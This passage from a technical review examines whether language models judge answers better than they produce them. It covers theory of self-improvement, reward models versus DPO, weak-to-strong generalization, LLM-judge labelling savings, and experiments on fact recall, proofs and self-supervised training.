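The gap is positive exactly when better replies tend to get larger weights. As with choosing between two answers, the judge only has to do better than chance. Song and colleagues reasonably expect a positive gap wherever verification is easier than generation, but a positive gap doesn't establish that verification is easier.

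The reweighting happens separately for each prompt, so it can't help with questions the generator always gets wrong. Suppose a generator always gets the easy half of a set of questions right and the hard half wrong. If developers pool all its answers and filter them with the judge from the opening example, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 80%, because the filter rejects more of the answers to hard questions. But the gap is zero, and the generator doesn't improve on any question, because it already gets the easy ones right and gives the judge only wrong answers to choose from on the hard ones.

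A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the maximum possible improvement. If all prompts are equally hard, the judge in the opening example recovers 47% of the possible improvement on the easier task and 6% on the harder one.

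Finally, the generator has to learn from the reweighted replies. If training reproduces their average quality to within an error $\varepsilon$, the new generator improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. It can also appear to improve by more than the gap, because fine-tuning may teach it the answer format that a benchmark requires. This is one reason to measure the gap directly instead of comparing test scores before and after training.

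### Sharpening

When the same model is both judge and generator, it isn't obvious how it could improve. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing a model's outputs can't create information the model lacked. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-improvement makes existing knowledge easier to extract. They call this process sharpening, which means training the model to put more probability on replies it already scores highly.

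They analyse the simplest possible score, the log-probability that the base model gives to the whole reply,

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

A model can easily compute the probability of any given reply. Finding the most probable reply is much harder, and in the worst case NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the satisfiability problem. The usual shortcut is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the most probable reply. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and follows it with either of two equally likely endings, and starts with "B" 40% of the time and always follows it with the same ending. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and produces a reply with a probability of 30%, although the reply starting with "B" has a probability of 40%.

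One way to sharpen a model is to sample many replies to each prompt, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune on what was kept. This can only work if the most probable reply turns up in the sample. Huang and colleagues measure how hard that is with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable reply to prompt $x$. If that reply has a probability of 1 in 20 for every prompt, the coefficient is 20, and 60 samples will include it about 95% of the time. A few bad prompts can dominate the average. With 99 prompts at a probability of 1 in 2 and one at 1 in a million, the coefficient is about 10,000.

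Huang and colleagues prove that for some classes of model, any method that only samples replies and evaluates their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the coverage coefficient. They also prove that the sample-and-fine-tune method needs close to this minimum, provided the model being trained can represent the distribution of the kept replies. Reinforcement learning on the same score has a similar guarantee under further assumptions, including that the most probable reply is more probable than any other by some fixed margin. In the worst case, the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the length of the reply. A version of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely replies can avoid depending on it if the class of models has extra structure.

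Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows most clearly what sharpening does. Its ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 11, so a reply that was $4/3$ times as probable as its rival becomes about 24 times as probable. This happens whether or not the reply is right. If a model gives a popular misconception 55% of the time and the truth 45% of the time, after the same training it gives the truth only about 10% of the time.

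The theorems thus guarantee that the model will converge on its most probable reply, but they only assume that this reply is good. The assumption holds often enough to be useful. In tests on several reasoning tasks, Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most probable of 50 sampled replies often beat greedy decoding, and that one model's correct solutions to maths problems had noticeably higher probability than its incorrect ones. But we should expect the assumption to fail on questions that the model consistently gets wrong, which are also the ones where its own judgement is least able to correct it.

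### Why reinforcement learning beats direct fine-tuning

Sharpening explains how a model could improve by searching more thoroughly for what it has already learned. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines a different possible benefit, a reduction in the number of human comparisons that training needs. Standard RLHF trains a reward model on the comparisons, then uses it to train the generator. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the generator directly on the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as reward models, but calculates the scores from the probabilities that the generator gives to the two replies. Training a reward model first can only lose information about what the labellers preferred, and sampling new replies from the generator can't restore it, yet the two-stage procedure usually works better in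 practice.

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under idealised conditions, the two procedures produce the same generator, however many comparisons there are and whichever replies they cover. They assume that both procedures find their exact optimum and that the reward model can represent exactly those scores that the generator's own probabilities can express.

They then test the two procedures on a summarisation task, using the Pythia family of open models. Both procedures use the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm. In the two-stage version, the current generator writes 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranks them, and the generator trains on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, this version's win rate is higher by roughly 10–12 percentage points, and the gap holds as the amount of human data varies. Training on almost three times as many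 prompts hardly helps, which counts against the idea that the generator just benefits from training on more of its own samples.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward function is often simpler than a good generator, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. In their maze example, a network can learn what counts as a solution just by seeing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without going through a wall, but learning to solve the maze directly from comparisons takes examples that settle which way to turn at every junction. A reward model trained on limited data will tend towards a simple rule, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider generators that are optimal under some simple rule. They prove that if the reinforcement learning step loses nothing, the two-stage procedure is equivalent to fitting the comparisons directly while restricting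 the search to those generators. The only known practical way to impose this restriction is to train a reward model.

This resolves the conflict with their own equivalence theorem, which applies when both networks can represent the same set of functions but doesn't cover how many examples each needs to find the right one. Choosing the next word well depends on everything that might follow it, whereas a reward model scores a finished reply. In their experiments, a reward model that scored whole replies predicted held-out comparisons better than one built from the same network's token probabilities.

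If the explanation is right, the advantage of reinforcement learning should disappear on tasks where judging is no simpler than generating. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks. In one, the model had to summarise each text in two words, which makes generation almost as simple as judging. The two-stage procedure gained at most about one percentage point of win rate. In the other, they replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary written by a person. To judge by this measure, a model has to know the reference summary, and a model that knows it can write it out. The two-stage procedure gained nothing on this task, although a further round of direct training raised the score slightly, so there was room for improvement.

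These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them, but each result has another possible reading. Two-word summaries may leave the judge little to distinguish. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to memorise or predict the reference summaries, so it may have been inaccurate. The experiments also cover only one task and use fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the alternatives. They also predict that the advantage should vanish with unlimited human data. The constant advantage in their experiments neither confirms nor refutes this, because they may have had far too little data.

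Their result supports a version of the premise that Leike's examples don't cover, that a judge can be easier to *learn* than a generator. Consistent with this, a reward model far smaller than the generator was about as useful for picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size. This is mildly encouraging for the weaker-judge claim, but the smaller model learned from people who could judge summaries. A simple rule that reproduces the labellers' mistakes is also easy to learn, and if a judge learned that rule, reinforcement learning would search among generators that are optimal under it.

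### How many labels a judge can save

Developers also use judges to measure how good a model is, but this use has a limit that depends on how the judge compares with the model. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's outputs as ground truth or apply rough corrections. Treating them as ground truth can be badly misleading. The judge in the opening example would accept 38% of the answers from a model that is right 30% of the time, and 74% from a model that is right 90% of the time. Developers can correct for this by working backwards from the judge's error rates, but they need some correct labels to learn those rates.

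A simple correction is to have the judge sort all the answers into accepted and rejected piles, have people label a random sample, and estimate the model's accuracy separately for each pile. The closer each pile is to all right or all wrong, the fewer labels are needed for the same precision.

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge helps most if its only mistakes are rejecting right answers. It then accepts 80% of the answers, all of them right, and rejects 20%, half of them right. Only the rejected answers are uncertain. Each of their labels has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the average variance over all answers is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, compared with $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ without the judge. The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, so the judge reduces it from 1,000 to about 560.

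More generally, if the model's answers and the judge's verdicts are both right with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half, the same calculation gives the smallest share of the labels that people still have to supply:

$$\frac{(1-p)/2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2p}.$$

This never falls below one half. So even with unlimited free verdicts and the most convenient pattern of mistakes, a judge that is no more accurate than the model under evaluation can't save more than half of the labels. If its verdicts were right 98% of the time instead, with the same pattern of mistakes, people would need to supply fewer than a fifth of them. (Labelling mostly the rejected pile could save more, but developers would first need to know that it was safe to skip the accepted one.)

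The limit matters most for the newest and most capable models, because developers may have no judge better at the task than the model being evaluated. They can use the model as its own judge and avoid much of the human labelling if the same-model claim holds for that task. Otherwise, they can at best halve the human labelling, however cheap the judge is to run.

### When a student can beat its teacher

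A weak teacher need not judge the student's answers, so a generation-verification gap can't explain how the student outperforms the teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) give an explanation in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the squared difference from the truth.

Let $T$ be the true function, $W$ the weak teacher's function and $S$ the student's. Write $\|A - B\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two functions over the inputs. The student chooses, from the set of functions it can learn, the one closest to the teacher's labels. The proof needs two conditions:

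- The set is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it.
- The set contains the truth. Learning theorists call this realisability.

Expanding the square gives

$$\|W - T\|^2 = \|W - S\|^2 + \|S - T\|^2 + 2\langle W - S,\, S - T\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average product of the two differences. The last term can't be negative. To see why, move the student a small fraction $t$ of the way towards the truth, to $S + t(T - S)$. By convexity and realisability, this function is also in the set, so it can't be closer to the teacher than $S$ is:

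$$\|W - S - t(T - S)\|^2 \ge \|W - S\|^2.$$

Multiplying out and dividing by $t$ leaves

$$2\langle W - S,\, S - T\rangle + t\,\|T - S\|^2 \ge 0,$$

and as $t$ shrinks to zero, so does the second term. The inner product must therefore be zero or more. Dropping it from the expansion and rearranging gives the result:

$$\|S - T\|^2 \le \|W - T\|^2 - \|W - S\|^2.$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the student's disagreement with the teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. A student that copies its teacher exactly has the same error as the teacher.

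If the student can learn any linear function of its pretrained features, including a constant, the inequality becomes an equality and the teacher's error splits into two parts. Suppose the teacher rates everything about 0.42 too high, which contributes $0.42^2$, or about 0.18, and also makes scattered errors unrelated to any of the student's features, which contribute 0.12. The student learns "the truth plus 0.42", which it can easily represent. It can't reproduce the scattered errors, so they average out with enough examples, and this is where the gain comes from.

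Developers can also measure the disagreement without ground truth, unlike the performance gap recovered. That would be very useful for supervising models whose answers nobody can check, but only if the conditions hold, since disagreement alone does not show that the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles and gave the "teacher" the better representation, the student's disagreement measured how much accuracy it had *lost*. The same happened when they pretrained both networks on little data, because the smaller network then learned the better representation. Model size alone therefore does not determine which model should count as strong.

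Real tasks will satisfy the conditions only approximately. Convexity holds if developers fine-tune only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not if they fine-tune the whole network. For a student that can only get within a squared error of $\varepsilon$ of the truth, Charikar and colleagues prove a looser bound with an extra term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which would cancel most of the 0.12 gain in the example, ignoring the constant in front. The bound also has terms for the limited number of examples. These shrink with the fourth root of that number, so halving them takes 16 times as much data.

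In synthetic experiments, the gain matched the disagreement almost exactly. The match was worse in a test on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fats. The student had learned its representation from a large set of molecules, and the teachers were eight much smaller networks. For all eight, the student's true error was larger than the simple bound, which is the teacher's error minus the disagreement. With the best teacher, for example, the bound would have been 0.90, but the actual error was 1.07. The bound still identified the best student, so it seems more useful for choosing among students than for guaranteeing a maximum error. The proof also doesn't cover classification, which includes most of the tasks on which Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong supervision.

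### What pretraining contributes

The bound for squared error assumes that the student has a good representation but doesn't explain where that representation comes from. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in a model simple enough to analyse. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the right answer depends only on how far the input lies along one hidden direction. As in real data, the inputs vary more along some directions than others. Pretraining consists of finding the direction of greatest variation with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that uses no labels.

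Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which in high dimensions is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the hidden one. When $d$ is 10,000, the typical correlation between the two is about 0.01. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that if the number of examples grows only in proportion to $d$, training makes essentially no progress, even on correct labels. This result depends on the hard kind of task they chose, in which the answer has no overall linear or quadratic trend along the hidden direction for the student to pick up.

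If the direction of greatest variation is close enough to the hidden direction, pretraining puts the student in a region where the pull of the correct answer outweighs the errors in the teacher's labels. Training then reduces the student's distance from the truth until it reaches a floor, part of which is $2\phi^2/\mu^2$. Here $\phi$ limits how far the teacher's errors can push training off course, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the task pulls the student back. The result bounds the student's distance from the truth, so whether the student beats its teacher also depends on the teacher's distance.

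The proof guarantees success only for a student that starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the task. In simulations, students that started up to about 50 degrees away also succeeded. Yao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real language models, using 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained each checkpoint to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The earliest checkpoints did badly. Later ones overtook the teacher, and then their accuracy levelled off. How well a linear classifier could identify the right answer from a checkpoint's activations predicted that checkpoint's success better than its pretraining loss did.

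This is good evidence that pretraining matters for language models, though principal component analysis is a very crude substitute for it. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that other theoretical work has found weak-to-strong gains without any pretraining. Their checkpoint results don't show whether the same would happen on tasks that people find hard to judge, because the experiment required correct labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

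Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model the true reward as a sum of components, one for each of several tasks, and each component depends on a single hidden direction. From pretraining, the student knows a small subspace that contains the direction for each task, but not the direction itself. The teacher is a small network that has already learned the direction for one task. The student then trains on the teacher's scores, mostly for inputs from that task's subspace.

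Knowing the subspace lets the student learn from far fewer examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace, regardless of the dimension $d$ of the full input. The teacher needs about $d^{p/2} s^{(p-2)/2}$, where a larger $p$ means that the signal is harder to detect. With $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 100$ and $p = 4$, that is about a thousand examples for the student and ten billion for the teacher. The student's figure also relies on transforming the teacher's scores before training on them. The student keeps what it has learned about other tasks if enough of its neurons are assigned to them. By contrast, Awano and Suzuki prove that ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward, with inputs drawn from the whole space, can make the student forget tasks whose directions resemble the target's.

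This result supports the idea that weak labels can bring out knowledge latent in a pretrained model. But it guarantees only that the student finds the direction to within the teacher's own error. It shows that a student can learn efficiently from a weak teacher without losing its other abilities, but not that it becomes more accurate than the teacher on the task it was taught.

### What replaces the premise

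These proofs about weak teachers assume that the student already represents the answer, or comes close, rather than that evaluation is easier than generation. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can learn the true function from its existing features. Yao and colleagues require the main direction in the pretraining data to be close to the right one, and Awano and Suzuki give the student a small subspace that contains the right direction.

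The other assumption is that the student does not readily learn the teacher's errors. In the squared-error bound, the student gains only from the errors it fails to reproduce, and in the analysis of pretraining, the teacher's bias sets a lower limit on the student's error. More capable students don't necessarily do better, because a richer representation may make both the truth and the teacher's mistakes easier to express. A student probably won't learn a human supervisor's random misreadings of questions. But if the supervisor consistently prefers confident answers, a model pretrained on human writing can probably recognise confidence well, and it may learn that preference along with the task.

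## Experiments on whether models judge better than they produce

The simplest test of the same-model claim has one model both produce and judge answers, then compares its scores. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked recent OpenAI and Google models about past stock prices, basketball results and lottery draws. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model they tested, produced almost no correct answers. They also showed it possible answers and asked whether each was correct. Half of them were, so random guessing would have scored 50% on average, but Nano scored 39%. The difference between Nano's judging and producing scores is still 39 percentage points, compared with 28 for the full-sized GPT 5.4, so a large difference doesn't by itself show that a model judges well.

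### What two accuracies can show

A guess at where the S&P 500 index closed on some day in 2009 is almost never right, while a guess at yes or no is right half the time. Davidson and colleagues find that the raw gap between judging and answering accuracy widens as models get smaller, although their judgement gets worse. GPT 5.4 judges 23 points better than guessing, the mid-sized GPT 5.4 Mini 13 points better, and Nano 11 points worse. The paper also defines a corrected score, which subtracts the accuracy a judge could get by always giving the more common verdict. If only one proposed answer in ten is wrong, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate, so a useful judge must be more accurate than that.

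The chance level also changes when a model judges its own answers. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, solves about 76% of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of competition maths problems, so a judge that accepted all its answers would be about 76% accurate. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had the same model check answers to 60 maths problems, and it was right 81–89% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. If those answers were right about as often as its MATH500 answers, the model beat accepting every answer by 5 to 13 points, a much smaller margin than the 31 to 39 points by which it beat a coin flip.

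Even corrected scores for producing and judging answers have no common unit. GPT 5.4 recalls 45% of the facts and judges 23 points above chance, but we can't tell from these numbers which ability is greater. These experiments can show whether a model's verdicts carry information about answers it often fails to produce, and whether training changes that. It helps to know both the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. The first rate divided by the second is the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right, as in the filtering example. The source of the wrong answers also matters, because a model may easily reject an error that a researcher planted and still accept its own errors.

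### Results from 2022 to 2024

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise short summaries that answered a question about a passage. The critiques helped people find 50% more flaws, a result Leike used as grounds for optimism. They helped with summaries by models and by other people, including some that people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise.

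Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to generate good answers, to discriminate good answers from bad ones, and to critique answers by stating what is wrong with them. Their measurements suggested that even large models detected flaws that they could not or did not describe. This matters when a person makes the final judgment, because a verdict such as "this summary is bad" can serve as a reward signal but doesn't help a person who doubts it find the flaw.

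*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) appears to find the opposite. It tested models' understanding by asking them to choose the right response from several and to answer questions about content they had generated. The models often produced better outputs than people did, but people did better on the tests of understanding. Because the comparison is with people, this is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that a model judges better than it produces. Suppose a person writes a good answer 60% of the time and recognises one 95% of the time, while a model scores 80% and 90%. The model is worse than the person at recognising good answers, but it still recognises them more reliably than it writes them.

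In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had models, including GPT-4, review and revise their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Accuracy tended to fall. They pointed out that in some earlier reports of successful self-correction, researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model did not have to judge whether its own answer was right.

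When a model already answers most questions correctly, revising its answers based on its own mediocre judgments can lower its accuracy. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, then flags 10% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones for revision. It would revise 95 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Even if it corrects all 25 wrong answers, its accuracy falls if it makes 26 of the 95 right answers wrong.

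Song and colleagues then measured the generation-verification gap, by their own definition, in several families of open models. When the judge reasoned step by step, the gap relative to the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. The gap also depended heavily on the task. On factual trivia, the models gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers. On sudoku, only the largest models gained much, which is surprising because sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve. A few lines of code can check a completed grid, but a small language model apparently can't check one reliably. So a task can be easier to check than to solve in general, even if a particular model is no better at judging answers to it than at producing them.

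### Recognising and recalling facts

Davidson and colleagues found that models judge facts much better than they recall them, at least at some stages of training, although Song and colleagues' result on trivia might suggest otherwise. Davidson's team invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, because nobody knows how often a commercial model has seen a given real fact. They fine-tuned eight open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences per fact. As training went on, they asked each model to supply the answer, to confirm the right answer and to reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

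All eight models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For a while, a model could judge facts well above chance but recall almost none of them, and this gap usually closed with further training. The training loss did not show when this was happening. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while verification accuracy declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level.

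They then changed the answers in the training sentences and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. None of the training sentences had marked the old answer as wrong. The models may have been recognising pairings they had seen before, which included both answers. Commercial models show a milder form of this. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were asked whether a song held a certain position in the Billboard chart in a certain week. They were more likely to wrongly accept a song if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

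The stock, basketball and lottery questions covered the years 2002 to 2024. The last column of this table is the ratio of the two acceptance rates.

| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 1.5 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
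| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 1.8 |

An acceptance from Nano makes an answer *less* likely to be right. Nano often declined to produce a fact, which was sensible given its record, but it never declined to judge one. More reasoning didn't help much. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of right answers instead of 71%, but also 57% of wrong ones instead of 46%, so the ratio between the two rates hardly changed. Its recall of facts stayed about the same.

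Judging can be very useful, though, when a model has partial knowledge of a subject. GPT 5.4 gives the correct final score of a 2013 basketball game about half the time. It accepts 80% of correct scores from that period and rejects 88% of incorrect ones. If two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right, Davidson and colleagues calculate that the model will accept only the correct score 70% of the time and only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. If the friends settle those cases by tossing a coin, they pick the right score about 84% of the time.

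In that example, somebody else supplies the right answer. The researchers also made the wrong scores by changing true ones by up to ten points, so they weren't the model's own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model can improve its recall by choosing among its own attempts. A model that can't recall a score will seldom have the right one among its attempts, which probably explains how both studies' findings about facts can be right.

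### Problems with known answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied what makes judging harder. They used 15 models, GPT-4o and others with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, as both generators and judges. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and verbal reasoning, and all had known answers that the judges didn't see. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and the judges saw eight of those answers, four right and four wrong where possible, so that guessing would be right about half the time. A problem counted as hard if most of the models usually failed it.

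As problems got harder, judges rejected a larger share of right answers, probably because a judge often tries to solve the problem itself and rejects a right answer when its own attempt is wrong. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. As generators got stronger, judges accepted a slightly larger share of right answers but caught a much smaller share of wrong ones, apparently because a more capable model's mistakes are more convincing.

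This second effect can cancel much of a strong generator's advantage. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers from either of two generators. It accepts 20% of the wrong answers from a weak generator that is right half the time, and 50% of the wrong answers from a stronger one that is right 70% of the time. After filtering, 80% of the weak generator's answers are right and 79% of the stronger one's. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect when filtering with GPT-4o as the judge, which shrank Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B by about three quarters.

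Judges that were better at solving problems were usually better at judging answers to them, but the size of the improvement depended on the problems' difficulty. On easy problems, greater solving ability made little difference. On medium problems, judging improved roughly in line with solving ability, and on hard problems it improved only once that ability passed a threshold. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful for filtering answers than Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, because neither helped much.

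These results somewhat weaken the same-model claim. If judging were a separate and easier skill, a model's ability to solve a problem would matter less to its verdicts. They also bear on the weaker-judge claim, since a fixed judge catches fewer errors as the generator improves. Still, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering raised accuracy in many cases.

*JudgeBench* (2024), by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, is a benchmark that tests whether judges can tell a correct response from an incorrect one. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by favoring the model that writes better. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, including on pairs that it had written. This puts $q$ just above one half in the earlier formula for choosing between two answers, where selection helps a little. Tan and colleagues also found that models that are better at solving the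 problems tend to be better at judging the pairs.

### Grading proofs

A correct final answer can rest on faulty reasoning, and a proof may have no final answer to check. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge proofs and other solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of the time, wrote the solutions. Human experts, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked support or built on an earlier mistake.

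Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. A model that accepts everything therefore scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 87% on steps and 90% on whole solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was close behind on both. GPT-4.1 scored 56% on steps, and Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, scored 54%.

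Because Pandit and colleagues also give the harmonic mean of the two shares, one can recover the shares themselves. If the ordinary mean is $m$ and the harmonic mean is $h$, the shares are

$$m \pm \sqrt{m(m-h)}.$$

The calculated rates for GPT-4.1 are 98% and 14%. Pandit and colleagues report that weak judges mark nearly every step as correct, so the 98% must be the share of correct steps that GPT-4.1 accepted, and the 14% the share of wrong steps it caught. A generator trained against such a judge would learn very little about its own errors.

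A model can appear much better at judging solutions than at producing them and still be a poor filter. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions (about 6%) were entirely correct, but its balanced accuracy in judging whole solutions was 78%. If it accepted 78% of correct solutions and 22% of incorrect ones, and judged its own work as well as the other models' work, it would approve about 3 of its 4 correct solutions and 15 of its 68 incorrect ones. Only about 17% of the solutions it approved would then be correct.

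This weakness was harder to see on older tests. A 72-billion-parameter model built to score mathematical steps scored 78 out of 100 for finding the first error on an earlier benchmark with mostly easier problems, but 37 on *Hard2Verify*. Even GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of only 71% when asked to name the first wrong step or confirm that there was none.

### Training one ability and testing the other

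If judging and producing came from a single ability, training either one should improve both. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained two copies of each model on the same mathematics problems for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They rewarded one copy for solving the problems and the other for correctly judging its own solutions, in batches that were half correct and half incorrect.

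Training the smallest model to solve problems did not noticeably improve its judgement of its own solutions, but training the models to judge made them about as good at solving as training them to solve did. Averaged over six benchmarks, the copies trained only to judge solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, in order of size, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained to solve. The copies trained to judge also wrote much less, with the largest using about 1,150 tokens per problem instead of about 4,460.

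Chen and colleagues suggest that practice in judging helps a model notice when its own reasoning goes wrong. To test this, they planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue them. The model trained to judge recovered more often than the original model or the one trained to solve problems. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average scores, 22.7% at 1.5 billion parameters and 40.3% at 7 billion.

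The asymmetry between the two directions is less clear in the largest model. Chen and colleagues had all the models judge solutions written by a different model. At 7 billion parameters, training to solve raised accuracy on this test from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training to judge, which raised it to 69.5%. At 3 billion, training to solve lowered it from 59.8% to 55.2%. Matching the gains from direct practice can also mean little, because those gains can be small. When the smallest model voted among 32 attempts on four benchmarks, the untrained version averaged 23.1%, the version trained to solve 23.4% and the version trained to judge 25.1%.

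In this study, a program compared each solution with a reference answer and signalled whether the model's verdict was right, so no model supervised itself. The study therefore shows that a model can be trained to judge well where the answers are known, and that developers shouldn't expect good judgement to develop as a by-product of better problem-solving. If a model's solutions keep improving while its judgement does not, the claim that it judges better than it produces may be true at the start of training but false by the end.

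### A model supervising itself

Qi and colleagues removed the reference answers. Their main task was the knights-and-knaves puzzle, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out from people's statements who is which. With eight people there are $2^8 = 256$ possible answers, but checking one only requires seeing whether each statement fits its speaker, so checking an answer clearly takes less work than finding one.

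The small models were still poor judges. Qi and colleagues showed each of them 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones, an overall accuracy of 55%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 100 answers. Gemma 3 1B accepted 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones. In a separate test on 60 puzzles, the much larger Gemma 3 27B was 68% accurate with a prompt written for these puzzles and 90% accurate with one of the general prompts. Whether a model appears able to judge its own work may therefore depend on the prompt.

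The researchers next trained models on their own verdicts, using DPO on pairs of answers in which the model had accepted one and rejected the other. They asked for each verdict 16 times and dropped the answers on which the model was undecided. Gemma 3 4B trained on puzzles with two or three people, and its accuracy on a test set with two to eight people rose from 31.0% to 40.7%. Training with correct labels raised it to 46.6%, so the model's own weak judgement produced about 60% of the improvement that correct labels did. The 1B model barely improved.

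On puzzles with six to eight people, self-training helped the 4B model less than correct labels did. The model solved 10.3% of these puzzles at the start. After training on its own verdicts about puzzles with two or three people, and then on puzzles with four or five, it solved 20.6%. With correct labels instead, the same sequence raised this to 28.2%. More rounds of self-training on the small puzzles gave diminishing returns and hardly changed the share of all puzzles that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, which stayed at about 78%. This fits the theory of sharpening, in which a model gets more reliable at giving answers it could already find.

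In another version, the model criticised its answer and then revised it. Of 100 answers from the 4B model, 59 were right before the first revision, which fixed 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones, leaving 74 right. The 1B model spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed, and training on its revisions brought no gain. A similar imbalance between fixed and spoiled answers probably explains Jie Huang and colleagues' results on self-correction. Training the 12B model on its own revisions raised its score from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct labels.

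Self-training also improved the 4B model's judgement. After one round, it accepted 31 of 50 right answers and 9 of 50 wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 3.4, up from 1.2. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that learning to solve doesn't teach judging. But the tasks and training methods differ, and both results come from a few small models.

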